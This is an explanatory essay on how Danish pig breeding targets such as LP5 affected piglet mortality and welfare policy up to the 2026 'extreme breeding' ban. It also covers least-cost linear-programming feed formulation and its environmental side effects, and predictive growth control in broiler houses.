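Selection for litter size began to work well around 1990, when breeding organisations adopted best linear unbiased prediction, a statistical method that can detect small genetic differences in large datasets. Knap and colleagues (2023) explain in *Genetic and phenotypic time trends of litter size, piglet mortality* that litter size is more heritable than piglet mortality and much easier to record, so breeding goals of the time concentrated on it. Danish breeders selected on total born, the number of piglets in the litter, dead or alive.

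The first three rows below come from the Danish figures that Knap and colleagues collected. The other rows are calculated from those three, assuming that the pre-weaning death rate is a share of piglets born alive.

| | 1992 | 2005 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piglets born per litter | 11.5 | 14.9 | 18.0 |
| Died at birth | 6.2% | 11.4% | 9.4% |
| Died between birth and weaning | 12.5% | 12.8% | 13.5% |
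| Total mortality | 18% | 23% | 22% |
| Deaths per litter | 2.1 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Deaths per 100 piglets weaned | 22 | 29 | 28 |

Between 1992 and 2005 the average litter grew by 3.4 piglets, and deaths per litter rose by 1.3. Almost all of the rise in the death rate came from deaths at birth. In 2004 Danavl, the Danish breeding organisation, wrote, "The success has almost become a problem!" That June it replaced total born as its litter target with LP5, the number of live piglets in a litter five days after birth. Most piglets that die do so in their first days, so a count on day five reflects most of the deaths.

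### Why LP5 still favours large litters

LP5 is the number of piglets born, *N*, times the share that survive to day five. If *m* is mortality:

LP5 = *N* × (1 − *m*)

If sows are scored by their number of surviving piglets, a sow with 16 piglets and 20% mortality scores 12.8. A sow with 20 piglets and 25% mortality scores 15, so she ranks higher even though she loses 5 piglets rather than 3.2. She would still rank higher at 35% mortality, with seven dead piglets and a score of 13.

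Under LP5, a piglet that dies in its first days counts the same as a piglet that was never born. A breeder who minds the deaths themselves could subtract a penalty *k* for each one. The two sows then tie when:

12.8 − 3.2*k* = 15 − 5*k*, which gives *k* ≈ 1.2

The smaller litter ranks higher only if the penalty for a death is more than about 1.2 times the value of a survivor. LP5 sets that penalty at zero, but it was still a clear improvement on total born, which would have ranked the litter of 20 higher at any death rate.

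This arithmetic shows what LP5 permits, but whether selection on it actually raises mortality depends on the genetic correlations. Nielsen, Su and colleagues (2013) estimated these in *Selection for increased number of piglets at day five after farrowing*, using first litters born to 42,807 Landrace and 33,225 Yorkshire sows in nucleus herds between 2004 and 2010.

| Genetic correlation | Landrace | Yorkshire |
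|---|---|---|
| Total born and mortality | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| LP5 and mortality | −0.43 | −0.57 |
| LP5 and total born | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The first two rows have opposite signs, so selection on total born tends to raise mortality, while selection on LP5 tends to lower it. Heritability in Landrace was 0.10 for total born and 0.09 for LP5. With a selection intensity of 1, the formula for correlated response predicts that mortality would rise by 0.09 genetic standard deviations per generation under the old target, total born, and fall by 0.13 under the new target, LP5. The third row shows that selection on LP5 would also keep increasing litter size.

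Both things happened. The table gives the genetic model's estimates of the changes over the period, followed by the changes recorded in the herds.

| Change, 2004–2010 | Landrace, genetic | Landrace, recorded | Yorkshire, genetic | Yorkshire, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP5 (piglets) | +1.7 | +1.4 | +2.2 | +2.1 |
| Total born (piglets) | +1.3 | +0.3 | +1.9 | +1.3 |
| Mortality to day five (percentage points) | −4.7 | −7.9 | −5.9 | −7.6 |

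LP5 rose by more than total born in both breeds, so both the number of deaths per litter and the death rate fell. The genetic estimates imply 0.4 fewer deaths per litter in Landrace and 0.3 fewer in Yorkshire. Mortality also fell in the largest quarter of litters. The recorded drop in mortality was bigger than the genetic one, which suggests that piglet care in the herds also improved.

These are good results for LP5, but they come from the first litters of purebred sows. Knap and colleagues point out that these litters are smaller than litters on commercial farms, which keep crossbred sows for longer. There was also no unselected control line, so the split between genetic and management effects depends on the statistical model.

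### What happened on production farms

Aarhus University's *New breeding goals to reduce pig mortality* describes a 2018 evaluation of LP5 by its researchers for the Danish veterinary authorities. Mortality in breeding herds had fallen until the mid-2010s. The researchers expected a small decline to follow on production farms, because genetic progress takes time to spread, but mortality there rose. In 2020, about 23% of piglets died, or 9.7 million out of 41.9 million.

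Lene Juul Pedersen, a professor of animal science at the university, blames the continuing growth in litter size. Sows often have more piglets than working teats. The piglets are lighter at birth, and each gets less colostrum, the first milk, which carries antibodies. Staff have to watch births, provide extra heat, feed milk replacer and move surplus piglets to nurse sows, which raise other sows' young, and piglets die where staff can't do all this. Moving piglets between litters can also spread disease and is hard on both the piglets and the nurse sow. Pedersen doubts that very large litters are profitable once a farm counts the labour.

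Differences between farms fit this explanation. *Productivity*, on the Danish farm advisory site LandbrugsInfo, puts average piglet mortality in 2024 at 21.4% on farms using DanBred genetics, the stock from the national breeding programme. The five best farms averaged 16.8% and weaned far more pigs per sow. Skilled managers can evidently handle large litters, but a breeding goal that relies on their skill will do worse on an average farm than in a nucleus herd. Muir's commercial hens had a similar problem in shared cages.

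The breeding organisation set the target, software ranked the pigs correctly by it, and farmers bought the sows. No one had to cheat to produce this outcome. LP5 included survival but gave it too little weight, and it left out the extra work, the surplus piglets' need for a teat and any deaths after day five. The Aarhus researchers proposed giving survival more weight than litter size and began to study whether breeders could select for survival to slaughter.

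### Revisions since 2018

DanBred, the company that sells the programme's breeding stock, reduced the weight on LP5 in 2018. According to The Pig Site's *New DanBred breeding goals released* (2018), it did so because litters were already so large that an additional live piglet was worth less than in 2004. DanBred also added a trait for sows whose piglets grow fast between birth and 30 kg.

A more direct correction came in the summer of 2022. Knap and colleagues cite two studies from that year that found LP5 insufficiently balanced and recommended selecting on total born and survival rate as separate traits. This lets a breeder choose how much weight to give survival instead of accepting the weight built into LP5. DanBred (2024) explains that its model now also estimates separately how well a sow keeps her piglets alive and how a piglet's own genes affect its survival. The herds report deaths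 until weaning, so the cut-off is no longer the fifth day.

Over the following year, survival in the breeding and multiplication herds improved by almost 5 percentage points in Duroc, 2.5 in Landrace and 1 in Yorkshire. Anders Vernersen heads the breeding department at the Danish Agriculture and Food Council, the industry body that develops the breeding goal. He said the new traits could not explain all of the improvement. The herds had also worked on management, especially the feeding of young sows. Duroc's gain of almost 5 points in a year is very fast for selection on a trait with low heritability, so his caution is sensible.

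DanBred has since added sow survival to its breeding goals. The earlier goals covered longevity and body conformation, but the new trait covers the sow's life from first mating to last farrowing. The data come from at least 100,000 crossbred sows a year on production farms. This addresses a weakness in the earlier data, because the programme now measures the trait under the conditions in which most sows live.

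In March 2025 the programme began to address the shortage of milk. DanBred's *New breeding goal will improve sows' ability to care for more piglets* (2025) describes a trait called litter weight gain. Staff first even out litters by moving piglets between sows. They weigh each litter after the move and again on day 21, and the difference is the sow's score. DanBred expects a gain of 3 kg per litter each year, equal to half a piglet more weaned.

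If sows can feed more piglets, farms should need fewer nurse sows. However, giving more milk could make sows lose body condition, as it does dairy cows. DanBred reports that litter weight gain correlates favourably with nearly all its other breeding traits. The sow survival records should show whether that is also true on production farms.

By 2026, the programme was no longer trying to enlarge litters much. In October, Bønløkke's *Ny prognose viser et balanceret avlsmål* (2026) reported a forecast that litter size would stay about the same in the coming years, and that nursing ability, piglet survival and sow survival would account for 69% of total genetic progress. A month earlier, 3tres3's *Genetics that improve robustness and survival* (2026) reported that piglet survival had improved by 1.6 percentage points over the previous two years. So the breeders now plan to raise the sow's capacity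 to match the size of her litter, rather than make the litter much smaller.

### Piglet and sow deaths up to 2025

The industry's national averages have improved recently. The 2024 figures come from the Danish Agriculture and Food Council's *Denmark publishes national average production data for 2024* (2025), and the 2025 figures come from the council's averages on LandbrugsInfo. The 2023 figures follow from the changes the council reported.

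| Year | Piglet mortality | Sow mortality | Piglets weaned per litter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 22.4% | 14.2% | 15.6 |
| 2024 | 21.7% | 14.4% | 15.9 |
| 2025 | 20.3% | 13.9% | 16.4 |

If piglet mortality here includes stillbirths, the average litter in 2025 had about 20.6 piglets, of which 4.2 died. That is slightly fewer deaths per litter than in 2024 but twice as many as in 1992.

The state auditor, Rigsrevisionen, gives higher figures. Its *Inspections of pig welfare* (2026) puts piglet mortality in 2024 at around 25%, or 10 million piglets, and sow mortality at about 17%. The report attributes the piglet figure to the industry but does not explain why it exceeds the industry's published average.

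Rounding can't account for a gap of more than three points. Nor can the time window, because the auditor refers to deaths within a few days of birth, which should give a lower figure than a count that runs to weaning. A more likely reason is that the two figures cover different farms. The council calculates its averages from productivity data collected from herds, and farms that keep such data may well lose fewer animals than farms that don't. A national total would include both. This could also explain the sow figures, but it is a guess. The council's series is more useful for following the trend because it is published every year on what appears to be the same basis, but the true level could be several points higher.

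Both sources agree that piglet mortality is higher than in the early 1990s, when it was around 17% according to the auditor. A government action plan for pigs expired in 2020 with several of its targets unmet, and the parties to a 2024 animal welfare agreement committed to reversing the rise in deaths. But the authorities were poorly equipped to act on breeding, because the auditor found that the official guidance for welfare inspections did not describe how to inspect breeding methods.

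### Balanced breeding and the EFSA opinion

Breeding companies say their critics are out of date. Knap and colleagues, most of whom work in the pig breeding industry, argue that breeders can improve litter size and survival together by selecting for both, which they call balanced breeding. In one company's sow lines, the genetic potential for total piglets born rose by 2.8 per litter between 2012 and 2022. Stillbirths fell by 0.53 per litter, mortality before weaning fell by 7.1%, and birth weight rose by 0.27 kg.

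Within any given year, larger litters still had higher death rates than average-sized ones, but a litter of a given size lost fewer piglets in 2022 than in 2001. Selection had lowered mortality without removing the unfavourable genetic correlation. Outside modern breeding programmes, Chinese Meishan pigs studied in France had 15.1 piglets per litter, and a smaller share of them died than in the much smaller Danish litters of 1992.

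The evidence shows that large litters don't inevitably mean rising mortality, but it is weaker as a description of the whole industry. Because the companies compete with one another, the article withholds their names and presents only one company's data for each analysis, chosen by the authors as representative. Most of the records come from nucleus herds, where LP5 also looked good. The companies also weight survival very differently. In 2023, survival traits made up 59% of the breeding goal at PIC, a large international breeder, and 29% at DanBred.

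Farmers and animal welfare groups disagree partly about what to count. Farmers treat mortality as a matter of efficiency, while welfare groups count the piglets that die. Knap and colleagues write that a higher death rate is economically acceptable if the number of survivors per litter still increases. They argue that balanced breeding satisfies both groups, because a country then loses fewer piglets for each one it weans.

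Denmark's figures support this only in part. Deaths per 100 weaned piglets rose from 22 in 1992, before effective selection for litter size, to 29 in 2005. They then fell to 28 in 2016, and the 2025 average works out at about 25. By this measure, which the breeders prefer, balanced breeding has so far reversed somewhat more than half of the earlier rise, with help from better management.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which gives the EU scientific advice, was more concerned with whether a sow can feed her litter. In its opinion *Welfare of pigs on farm* (Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues, 2022), EFSA concluded that breeding for litters that consistently exceed the number of functional teats hinders the welfare of sows and piglets. It also recommended that farms use artificial rearing, in which piglets grow up without a sow, only as a last resort. It listed prolonged hunger, separation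 stress and being unable to suck among the most serious welfare problems for piglets.

Knap and colleagues criticise the opinion for relying on old or limited data. That may be fair about mortality trends, but it doesn't answer the point about teats. A farm can have 20 piglets per litter and low mortality if its staff move the surplus to nurse sows or feed them by machine. The statistics count those piglets as survivors but don't show the sows that raise them. Mortality is a proxy for welfare, and a breeder can reduce it without giving each piglet a teat. French breeders added the number of functional teats to their breeding goal in 2002, when they too stopped selecting on the total number of piglets born.

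### The 2026 election and the ban on extreme breeding

Pig farming became one of the main themes of Denmark's general election in spring 2026, which Payne (2026) calls the "Pig Election" in *How Denmark's 'Pig Election' Rewrote Factory Farm Politics*. Campaigners often said that 25,000 piglets die every day. After the industry published its average piglet mortality rate for 2025, the animal welfare organisation Dyrenes Beskyttelse recalculated the number as 24,137, according to B.T.'s *Dødeligheden blandt pattegrise faldt en anelse sidste år* (2026). Its director, Britta Riis, was unimpressed, saying that the rate had gone up and down before. The industry's averages have now fallen for two consecutive years, which is encouraging but too short a period to show a lasting decline.

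The four parties that formed a government in June promised in their programme, Regeringen (2026), to ban "extreme breeding" in pig production. They want the ban fully in force by 2035. They also promised to enforce the existing ban on tail docking by 2030, stop farmers confining sows around birth and during nursing, and end all exceptions to a minimum weaning age of four weeks.

The programme does not define extreme breeding. B.T. explains it as breeding more piglets than a sow can manage, which is close to EFSA's concern but is not yet an enforceable rule. Krøll (2026) reports in *Griseproducent raser mod regeringsgrundlaget* that Jesper Madsen, who keeps about 2,500 sows in western Jutland, asked whether he was supposed to put a note in front of the sow saying "max. 12 foetuses". Madsen has a point, because the breeding organisation decides what sort of sows are on offer.

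The choice of measure will matter as much as the ban itself. Farms with enough nurse sows and night staff could meet a limit on piglet mortality without changing litter size. A limit on average litter size would be simple to check, but would treat a breed with many teats and sturdy piglets the same as one without. A limit on live-born piglets per functional teat would come closest to what EFSA described, and breeders could meet it with smaller litters or more teats, but it would do little for piglets born too weak to suck. Any of these measures would work better as part of the breeding goal, where it would affect every later generation, than as a check on individual farms.

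The government has left the details to the "pig four-party talks", which have seven participants despite the name: the government, the Danish Agriculture and Food Council, Dyrenes Beskyttelse, a conservation society, a food workers' union and two business federations. On 30 September, ministers presented the terms of reference and named Jacob Bundsgaard, a former mayor of Aarhus, as chair. B.T.'s *Syv parter skal forsøge at nå til enighed om fremtidens griseproduktion* (2026) reports that an expert committee will supply the evidence and that the government is prepared to act alone if the talks fail. The environment minister, Maria Reumert Gjerding, said the decision to make the changes was already settled and the participants would discuss how to make them.

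A week earlier, the government had paused permits for new or larger conventional pig units for twelve months. The minister for nature and animal welfare, Christian Rabjerg Madsen, said it was common sense not to approve barns under the old rules while new rules were on the way, according to B.T.'s *Regeringen indfører midlertidigt stop for ny svineproduktion* (2026). H.C. Gæmelke, who chairs the council's pig section, replied that farmers had agreed to talks about developing pig production, not winding it down.

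The government had promised a bill in its programme, but ministers introduced the stop with immediate effect, and on 18 November members of parliament pressed two of them on its legal basis. *V-ordfører om midlertidigt grisestop* (Wolfenberg, 2026) reports that the government still refused to release its original legal assessment. The talks begin in January 2027, with recommendations due by the end of June. Before then, the minister and parliament's animal welfare spokespeople are touring the country to collect views, including those of people who live next to pig farms (Andersen, 2026, *Grisefireparten får seks måneder til at sætte retning for dansk griseproduktion*).

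## Feed mixed by computer at least cost

A new breeding goal takes years to reach ordinary farms, but a feed mill can change its recipes every week as prices move. Mills usually find the cheapest adequate recipe with a method called least-cost formulation. IBM's *Linear Programming*, a 1960s manual for feed manufacturers, reported that many of the major companies already used the technique and that companies without it often could not compete on cost. Trouw Nutrition's *Least cost formulation* (2022) says the mathematics has not changed for decades and is the basis of feed formulation worldwide.

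### The linear program

A nutritionist gives the software the price of each ingredient, its nutrient content, and a minimum or maximum for each nutrient in the finished feed. Let *x*₁ be the kilograms of the first ingredient in a tonne of feed, *p*₁ its price per kilogram and *a*₁ its content of some nutrient, and so on for all *n* ingredients. The software then solves:

minimise *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*x*ₙ

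subject to *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ = 1,000

and, for every nutrient, minimum ≤ *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*x*ₙ ≤ maximum

No ingredient amount can be negative. The program is linear because, in the model, doubling the amount of an ingredient doubles its cost and the nutrients it supplies. Real digestion does not follow this rule exactly. Pomar, Andretta and Remus (2021) point out in *Feeding Strategies to Reduce Nutrient Losses* that insoluble fibre from one ingredient lowers the digestibility of most other things in the feed.

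Like the barn software at its ammonia limit, a feed program chooses a recipe that exactly meets some of its limits. If a recipe had something to spare on every nutrient, the mill could save money by swapping some of an expensive ingredient for a cheap one. Each kilogram swapped saves the same amount, so the swapping continues until a limit blocks it. As a rule, the cheapest recipe contains as many ingredients as there are limits it meets exactly. *Least-cost diets to teach optimization and consumer behavior* (2023) applies this theorem to human diets. IBM's sample chicken feed used 12 of the 18 available ingredients and met exactly 12 limits, including the one on total weight.

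The software also reports a shadow price for each limit, which is the change in the lowest possible cost when that limit moves by one unit. A limit that the recipe doesn't reach has a shadow price of zero. In IBM's example, the feed had to contain at least 22% protein. For small changes, lowering that minimum would have saved about 2 cents a ton for each tenth of a percentage point. A similar calculation gives the price at which an unused ingredient would enter the recipe. Barley cost $63 a ton, and its price would have had to fall to $44.95.

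### A feed with three ingredients

A hypothetical pig feed is made from maize, soybean meal and synthetic lysine. Lysine is an amino acid, a building block of protein, and is usually the first to run short in a maize-based diet. The feed's protein content here means crude protein, which laboratories calculate by multiplying nitrogen content by 6.25.

| | Price per kg | Protein | Lysine |
|---|---|---|---|
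| Maize | $0.20 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Soybean meal | $0.30 | 46% | 2.7% |
| Synthetic lysine | $5.00 | 95% | 78% |

A tonne must contain at least 10 kg of lysine and 140 kg of protein. The protein minimum stands in for all the other amino acids. With *s* kilograms of soybean meal and the rest maize, the lysine limit gives:

0.002 × (1,000 − *s*) + 0.027*s* = 10, so *s* = 320

The feed contains 680 kg of maize and 320 kg of soybean meal and costs $232. Adding one more kilogram of lysine would mean replacing 40 kg of maize with soybean meal, which costs 10 cents more per kilogram, so the shadow price of lysine is $4 per kilogram.

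The software leaves synthetic lysine out of the mix because it is too expensive. One kilogram of lysine and 30.1 kg of maize can replace 31.1 kg of soybean meal, which saves $3.31 before counting the price of the lysine. The software would therefore include lysine at any price below $3.31 per kilogram, but it costs $5.

The recipe contains 202 kg of protein, 62 kg more than the minimum. The objective function does not include this surplus, and the protein minimum has a shadow price of zero. But the surplus contains about 10 kg of nitrogen. Pigs cannot store amino acids they don't use, so they break them down and excrete the nitrogen, mainly in urine.

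The nutritionist could add one constraint to the program, limiting protein to 170 kg per tonne. Alternatively, a government could charge the mill for each kilogram of nitrogen in the feed.

| | Maize (kg) | Soybean meal (kg) | Synthetic lysine (kg) | Protein (kg) | Ingredient cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nitrogen rule | 680 | 320 | 0 | 202 | $232.00 |
| Protein limit of 170 kg | 767 | 230 | 2.9 | 170 | $236.87 |
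| Nitrogen charge of $1.50 per kg | 849 | 145 | 5.6 | 140 | $241.49 |
| No nitrogen rule, lysine at $2 | 849 | 145 | 5.6 | 140 | $224.62 |

The limit cuts nitrogen by 16% and raises the cost of ingredients by 2%. The charge has a more abrupt effect because replacing soybean meal with synthetic lysine costs about $0.96 for every kilogram of nitrogen removed, from the first to the last. A charge of $0.90 would leave the recipe unchanged, and a charge of $1 would push protein down to the minimum.

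The last row has no nitrogen rule. When synthetic lysine is cheap, the same program picks the low-protein recipe because it saves money. Pomar and colleagues found this effect when they simulated Canadian diets for pigs between 25 and 50 kg. They added synthetic amino acids one after another, starting with lysine, which let them halve the soybean and canola meal. Protein fell from 22.3% to 16.5% of the feed, nitrogen excretion from 42 to 24 g per pig per day, and feed cost by 11% at January 2021 prices. The simulation assumed that the pigs would grow equally well on every diet. Here a falling price had the same effect as an environmental constraint, but a rise in the price of amino acids could reverse it.

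### Side effects in manure, on land and in the animal

Nitrogen losses are large even on well-run farms. According to *Environmental Impacts of Pig and Poultry Production*, a 2021 review, pigs in many commercial systems rarely retain more than 35% of the nitrogen they eat. Some of the rest escapes from manure as ammonia, and some can leach from fields where farmers spread the manure.

A feed can improve the feed conversion ratio and still increase ammonia. In *Reducing environmental impacts of feed using multiobjective formulation* (2021), Méda, Garcia-Launay and colleagues modelled a broiler feed with extra amino acids. The ratio fell from 1.73 to 1.65, but nitrogen excretion and ammonia both rose by about 14%.

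Formulators also add more phosphorus than animals need in case some of it proves indigestible, and the excess can end up in lakes and rivers, where it feeds algae. A 2020 Swiss-based pig trial, *Dietary Calcium to Digestible Phosphorus Ratio for Optimal Growth Performance*, compared diets at the recommended level with diets containing 16% less digestible phosphorus in the growing phase and 29% less in the finishing phase. The lower-phosphorus diets cut estimated phosphorus excretion by 41%, from 516 to 303 g per pig, with no loss of growth.

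Some side effects occur far from the farm. France imports most of its soybean meal from South America, where farming still drives deforestation. In *Eco-Friendly Feed Formulation and On-Farm Feed Production*, de Quelen, Brossard and colleagues (2021) put soybean meal's climate impact at four times that of rapeseed meal, although its price and protein content are only 30–40% higher. A program that uses only price and nutrient data will often pick soybean meal.

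The carbon footprint of soybean meal depends heavily on where the soy comes from. Méda and colleagues cite an average of 1.34 kg of CO₂-equivalent per kilogram for Brazilian meal. *Towards a methodology to formulate sustainable diets for livestock* (Mackenzie, Leinonen and colleagues, 2016) uses 0.15 kg for Canadian pig diets, half its figure for rapeseed meal. A formulator who enters one figure for all soybean meal could therefore make the wrong substitution.

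Fibre and satiety are easy to overlook because a shortage may not slow growth. IBM's sample feed had a maximum of 5% fibre and no minimum, and the cheapest recipe contained about 3.2%. Without a minimum, a recipe will be high in fibre only if a fibrous ingredient happens to be cheap.

This matters most for animals on rations. Fattening pigs in one of the French systems that Méda and colleagues modelled got at most 2.6 kg of feed a day, and farmers commonly restrict pregnant sows' feed to stop them getting fat. A small, concentrated meal can meet every nutrient minimum and still leave the animal hungry. The EU's 2008 pig welfare directive requires farms to give pregnant sows enough bulky or high-fibre food to satisfy their hunger and need to chew, but it doesn't set an amount, so the formulator has to choose one.

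### Putting environmental terms in the objective

Méda and colleagues tested a method called multi-objective formulation. The software first finds the least-cost recipe and records its cost and environmental impacts. It then searches again with a new objective function, in which a subscript 0 marks the least-cost recipe's value:

minimise (1 − α) × cost/cost₀ + α × (0.4 × climate/climate₀ + 0.2 × energy/energy₀ + 0.2 × land/land₀ + 0.2 × phosphorus/phosphorus₀)

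α ranges from 0, where only cost counts, to 1, where only environmental impact counts. The researchers increased α until a further step would have raised the cost index by more than it lowered the environmental index. They also required that none of six impacts rise by more than 5% per kilogram of feed. The table shows their modelled results for conventional French feeding programmes.

| Change from least-cost feed | Pigs | Broilers |
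|---|---|---|
| Feed price per tonne | +2% | +3% |
| Climate impact per tonne of live animal | −7% | −9% |
| Land use per tonne of live animal | −9% | +3% |
| Acidification per tonne of live animal | −2% | −2% |
| Farm's gross margin | −3% | −11% |

Feed is the main cost and margins are thin, so a small percentage rise in feed price cuts the margin by a larger percentage. If the whole loss of margin counts as the cost of cutting emissions, pig farmers pay about €40 per tonne of CO₂-equivalent avoided and broiler farmers about €95.

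Acidification, which comes mostly from ammonia, barely changed. Like the old objective, the new one had no term for acidification, and the pigs excreted as much nitrogen as before.

Feeding trials can show whether pigs do well on such recipes. De Quelen and colleagues fed 96 pigs from 40 to 115 kg on a least-cost diet, a multi-objective diet, or a multi-objective diet made mainly from local crops. Automatic feeders recorded each pig's intake. Per kilogram of weight gained, the first multi-objective diet had a 15% lower climate impact than the least-cost diet and needed 35% less phosphorus. The local diet cut the climate impact by 19% but needed 22% more land, because peas and beans yield less than cereals. Growth was almost identical in all three groups. Over the whole trial, pigs on the local diet ate about 4% more feed per kilogram gained. This difference was not statistically significant,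 but with about 30 pigs in each group, the trial could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

The choice of weights affects the result. When Mackenzie and colleagues minimised one environmental impact at a time, that impact fell in every case, but other impacts and the cost of the diet rose. According to Méda and colleagues, the diet with the lowest climate impact in that study cut emissions by 18% and raised acidification, water pollution and feed cost by about 25% each.

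The benefits also shrink when every mill seeks the same low-impact ingredients, which are scarce. Protein crops such as peas cover only 2% of France's cultivated land. Méda and colleagues cite a regional study in which the reduction in climate impact fell from 14% to 8% for pig feed, and from 13% to 5% for broiler feed, once pigs, broilers and cattle competed for the same ingredients.

Wheat middlings, a by-product of flour milling, have a climate impact 75% lower than that of wheat, partly because analysts divide a mill's emissions among its products by market value. If many formulators bought middlings for their low impact, the price would rise, and so would the emissions assigned to them. This is close to Goodhart's law, since the 75% figure depends on prices in a market where few people are yet acting on it.

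Cost per tonne of feed is a proxy for what farmers want, which is cheap production. Méda and colleagues tested a least-cost pig feed with 7% less energy than the standard feed. It was €10 a tonne cheaper and had an 11% lower climate impact per tonne. But the pigs could eat as much as they liked, and they ate more of it to gain the same weight. The climate impact per tonne of pig was 6% higher, and the farm's margin fell from €188 to €150 per tonne of pig.

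Ag Proud's *Formulating a profit maximization ration* advises farmers to seek "least-cost production, not least-cost diets". One way is to divide each ingredient's price by its energy content before minimising cost, as *Economic and environmental assessments of combined genetics and nutrition optimization strategies* did in 2021. This removes the reward for diluting the feed but does not correct for other effects on growth.

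### Adjusting the diet to each pig

Even a feed matched exactly to the average pig wastes nutrients. Farms usually give a whole group the same feed for weeks, and *Precision pig feeding* (Pomar and Remus, 2019) explains that a pig's appetite grows faster than its nutrient requirements. The feed should therefore become less concentrated as the pig gets older. Requirements also differ among pigs of the same age. Nutritionists set the recipe for the pigs with the highest requirements, because underfeeding visibly harms growth and overfeeding does not.

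In precision feeding, a feeder blends a rich feed with a poor one, and software adjusts the proportions daily, either for the whole group or for each pig. For individual feeding, an electronic tag identifies each pig, and the software estimates its needs from its recent intake and weight. Pomar and colleagues summarise trials that compared both methods with a conventional programme of three successive feeds. Group feeding cut nitrogen excretion by 12%. Individual feeding cut lysine intake by 27% and nitrogen excretion by nearly 30%, without harming growth. Pomar and colleagues expect feed costs to fall by 1–3% with the group method and 8–10% with the individual one.

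Individual feeding remains rare on commercial farms because it needs special feeders and sensors. In *Daily diet adjustments based on predefined group feeding curves*, Camargo, Furtado and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler version at a commercial site in Brazil. They divided 630 male pigs among 30 pens. For 89 days, half the pens received four feeds in succession, and the other half received daily blends that moved gradually from one feed to the next. A robot on a rail delivered both. The blends followed a fixed schedule, with no measurement of individual pigs.

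Lysine intake fell by 5% and growth did not change. Blood urea, which rises when an animal breaks down surplus protein, was 10% lower at the end of the first phase, which could have been chance, and clearly lower, by 35%, at the end of the second. The researchers did not measure nitrogen in manure, and they took blood from only one pig per pen. Still, the trial was large and run under ordinary farm conditions, so it is good evidence that a fixed schedule can save some protein without slowing growth.

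Adjusting feed more finely can also reduce profit. In Méda and colleagues' simulation, replacing two feeds with ten successive blends cut nitrogen excretion by only 5% and lowered the farm's margin by 8%. The blends followed the group's average needs more closely, which left less surplus for the pigs with the highest requirements.

### Variable ingredients and safety margins

The protein content of soybean meal can vary from load to load, and a least-cost recipe leaves no margin for that variation. If the nutrient tables are right on average, roughly half of all batches will fall short of any minimum that the recipe meets exactly. Nutritionists therefore add a safety margin, either by raising the minimum or by assuming that ingredients contain less than the tables show.

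In the three-ingredient example, a cautious nutritionist might enter soybean meal at 2.5% lysine instead of 2.7%. The recipe then needs 348 kg of the meal instead of 320 kg, which adds $2.78 per tonne to the cost of the feed and 1.7 kg of nitrogen to an average batch. The nutritionist sees the higher cost, which does not account for the extra nitrogen.

Better information about ingredients can replace some of the safety margin. IBM advised manufacturers to weigh the cost of testing ingredients against the cost of the margin. This comparison leaves out pollution, so it favours too little testing. De Quelen and colleagues analysed their ingredients before mixing and adjusted the recipes to match. They suggest that this may explain why their pigs grew well on by-products that had slowed growth in earlier studies. Wide margins are still common for minerals. *Effect of strategic nutrient reduction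 and exogenous enzyme supplementation* (2025) links them to phosphorus pollution, and surplus copper and zinc to antimicrobial resistance.

### The formulators' reply

Formulators can answer that if the program leaves out a value, the user can add it as a constraint. In the three-ingredient example, adding a nitrogen limit took one line. *Sustainable swine feeding programs require the convergence of multiple dimensions* (2022) describes feed companies beginning to add limits on environmental impacts, and suggests limits on ingredients high in copper and zinc.

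Formulators have also long used constraints to account for things they could not measure. IBM's manual describes manufacturers who suspected that some ingredients contained unidentified growth factors and so required a minimum of fish meal, whey or alfalfa. Others limited ingredients to control the feed's smell, texture and appearance. A formulator could likewise require a minimum of sugar beet pulp to help animals feel full, even without a perfect measure of hunger.

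The reply is mathematically correct, but it does not explain why anyone would add the constraint. Manufacturers had a commercial reason to protect growth and smell, because customers would notice if either suffered, but ammonia mostly bothers other people. Once a nitrogen limit is in the program, the printout shows its shadow price as a cost per tonne, with no matching figure for the benefit, so the limit is an obvious first target for a manager looking for savings. Pomar and colleagues note that the best recipe for society may not be the best for the producer, and they call for policies that share the cost with consumers and the rest of the industry.

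Existing constraints also need scrutiny, because a nutrient "requirement" is usually the amount that gives the best growth or yield. Pomar and colleagues estimate that feeding pigs 90% of their lysine requirement would cut nitrogen excretion by nearly 20% and protein gain by about 5%. They also note that some amino acids support the immune system and the gut, so pigs in dirty conditions may need different amounts. A feed that meets every listed requirement can therefore be wrong for a sick herd.

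## Automatic control of growth in broiler houses

Broilers are chickens raised for meat, and a modern house holds 30,000 to 40,000 of them. *Broiler FCR Optimization Using Norm Optimal Terminal Iterative Learning Control* (Johansen, Jensen and colleagues, 2021) describes birds that arrive weighing 42 g and reach 2,050 g in 34 days, an average gain of about 59 g a day.

A broiler house can work as a closed control loop. Birds step onto weighing platforms, and a computer averages the readings and records feed, temperature, humidity and gases. The farmer has a target weight for each day, often from the breeding company's published growth curve. When the flock's average weight drifts from the target, the controller can change the feed, lighting or temperature. Pig barns can use cameras instead of scales to estimate weight.

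An ordinary climate controller uses only air temperature as feedback. If the birds pant or huddle at the set temperature, somebody has to notice and change the setting.

### Predictive control of feed

Predictive control adds a model that forecasts the animals' weight. Demmers, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Predictive Control of Broiler Chicken and Pig Growth*, trained a small neural network to predict growth from feed. Every day, their software looked for the feeding plan with the lowest total, over all the days left until slaughter, of:

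*a*(*w* − *r*)² + *b* *f* + *c*(Δ√*f*)²

For each day, *w* is the predicted weight, *r* is the weight on the reference curve and *f* is the feed per bird. Δ√*f* is the change in √*f* since the day before, and the constants *a*, *b* and *c* set how much each term counts. The plan also had to bring the birds to the target slaughter weight by its end. The birds got only the first day's ration from each plan, because the software made a new plan the next day from the latest weights.

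The first term keeps the flock on the growth curve, the second saves feed, and the third avoids sudden changes in ration that might stress the birds. The formula has no term for leg health, heart health or ammonia levels, so any protection against problems with these has to come from the choice of curve.

Earlier controllers were less accurate. In 2003, Aerts and colleagues controlled growth through feed in a laboratory. *Online Growth Control as an Advance in Broiler Farm Management* (Cangar, Aerts and colleagues, 2007) gives an average error of 3.7–6% for small experiments of this kind. The group's later trials under commercial conditions had errors of 7–9%. The system in *An Automatic Growth and Nutrition Control System for Broiler Production* (Parsons, Stacey and colleagues, 2004) controlled growth by blending two feeds on a commercial farm with eight houses. Birds reached the right weight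 except when disease slowed their growth.

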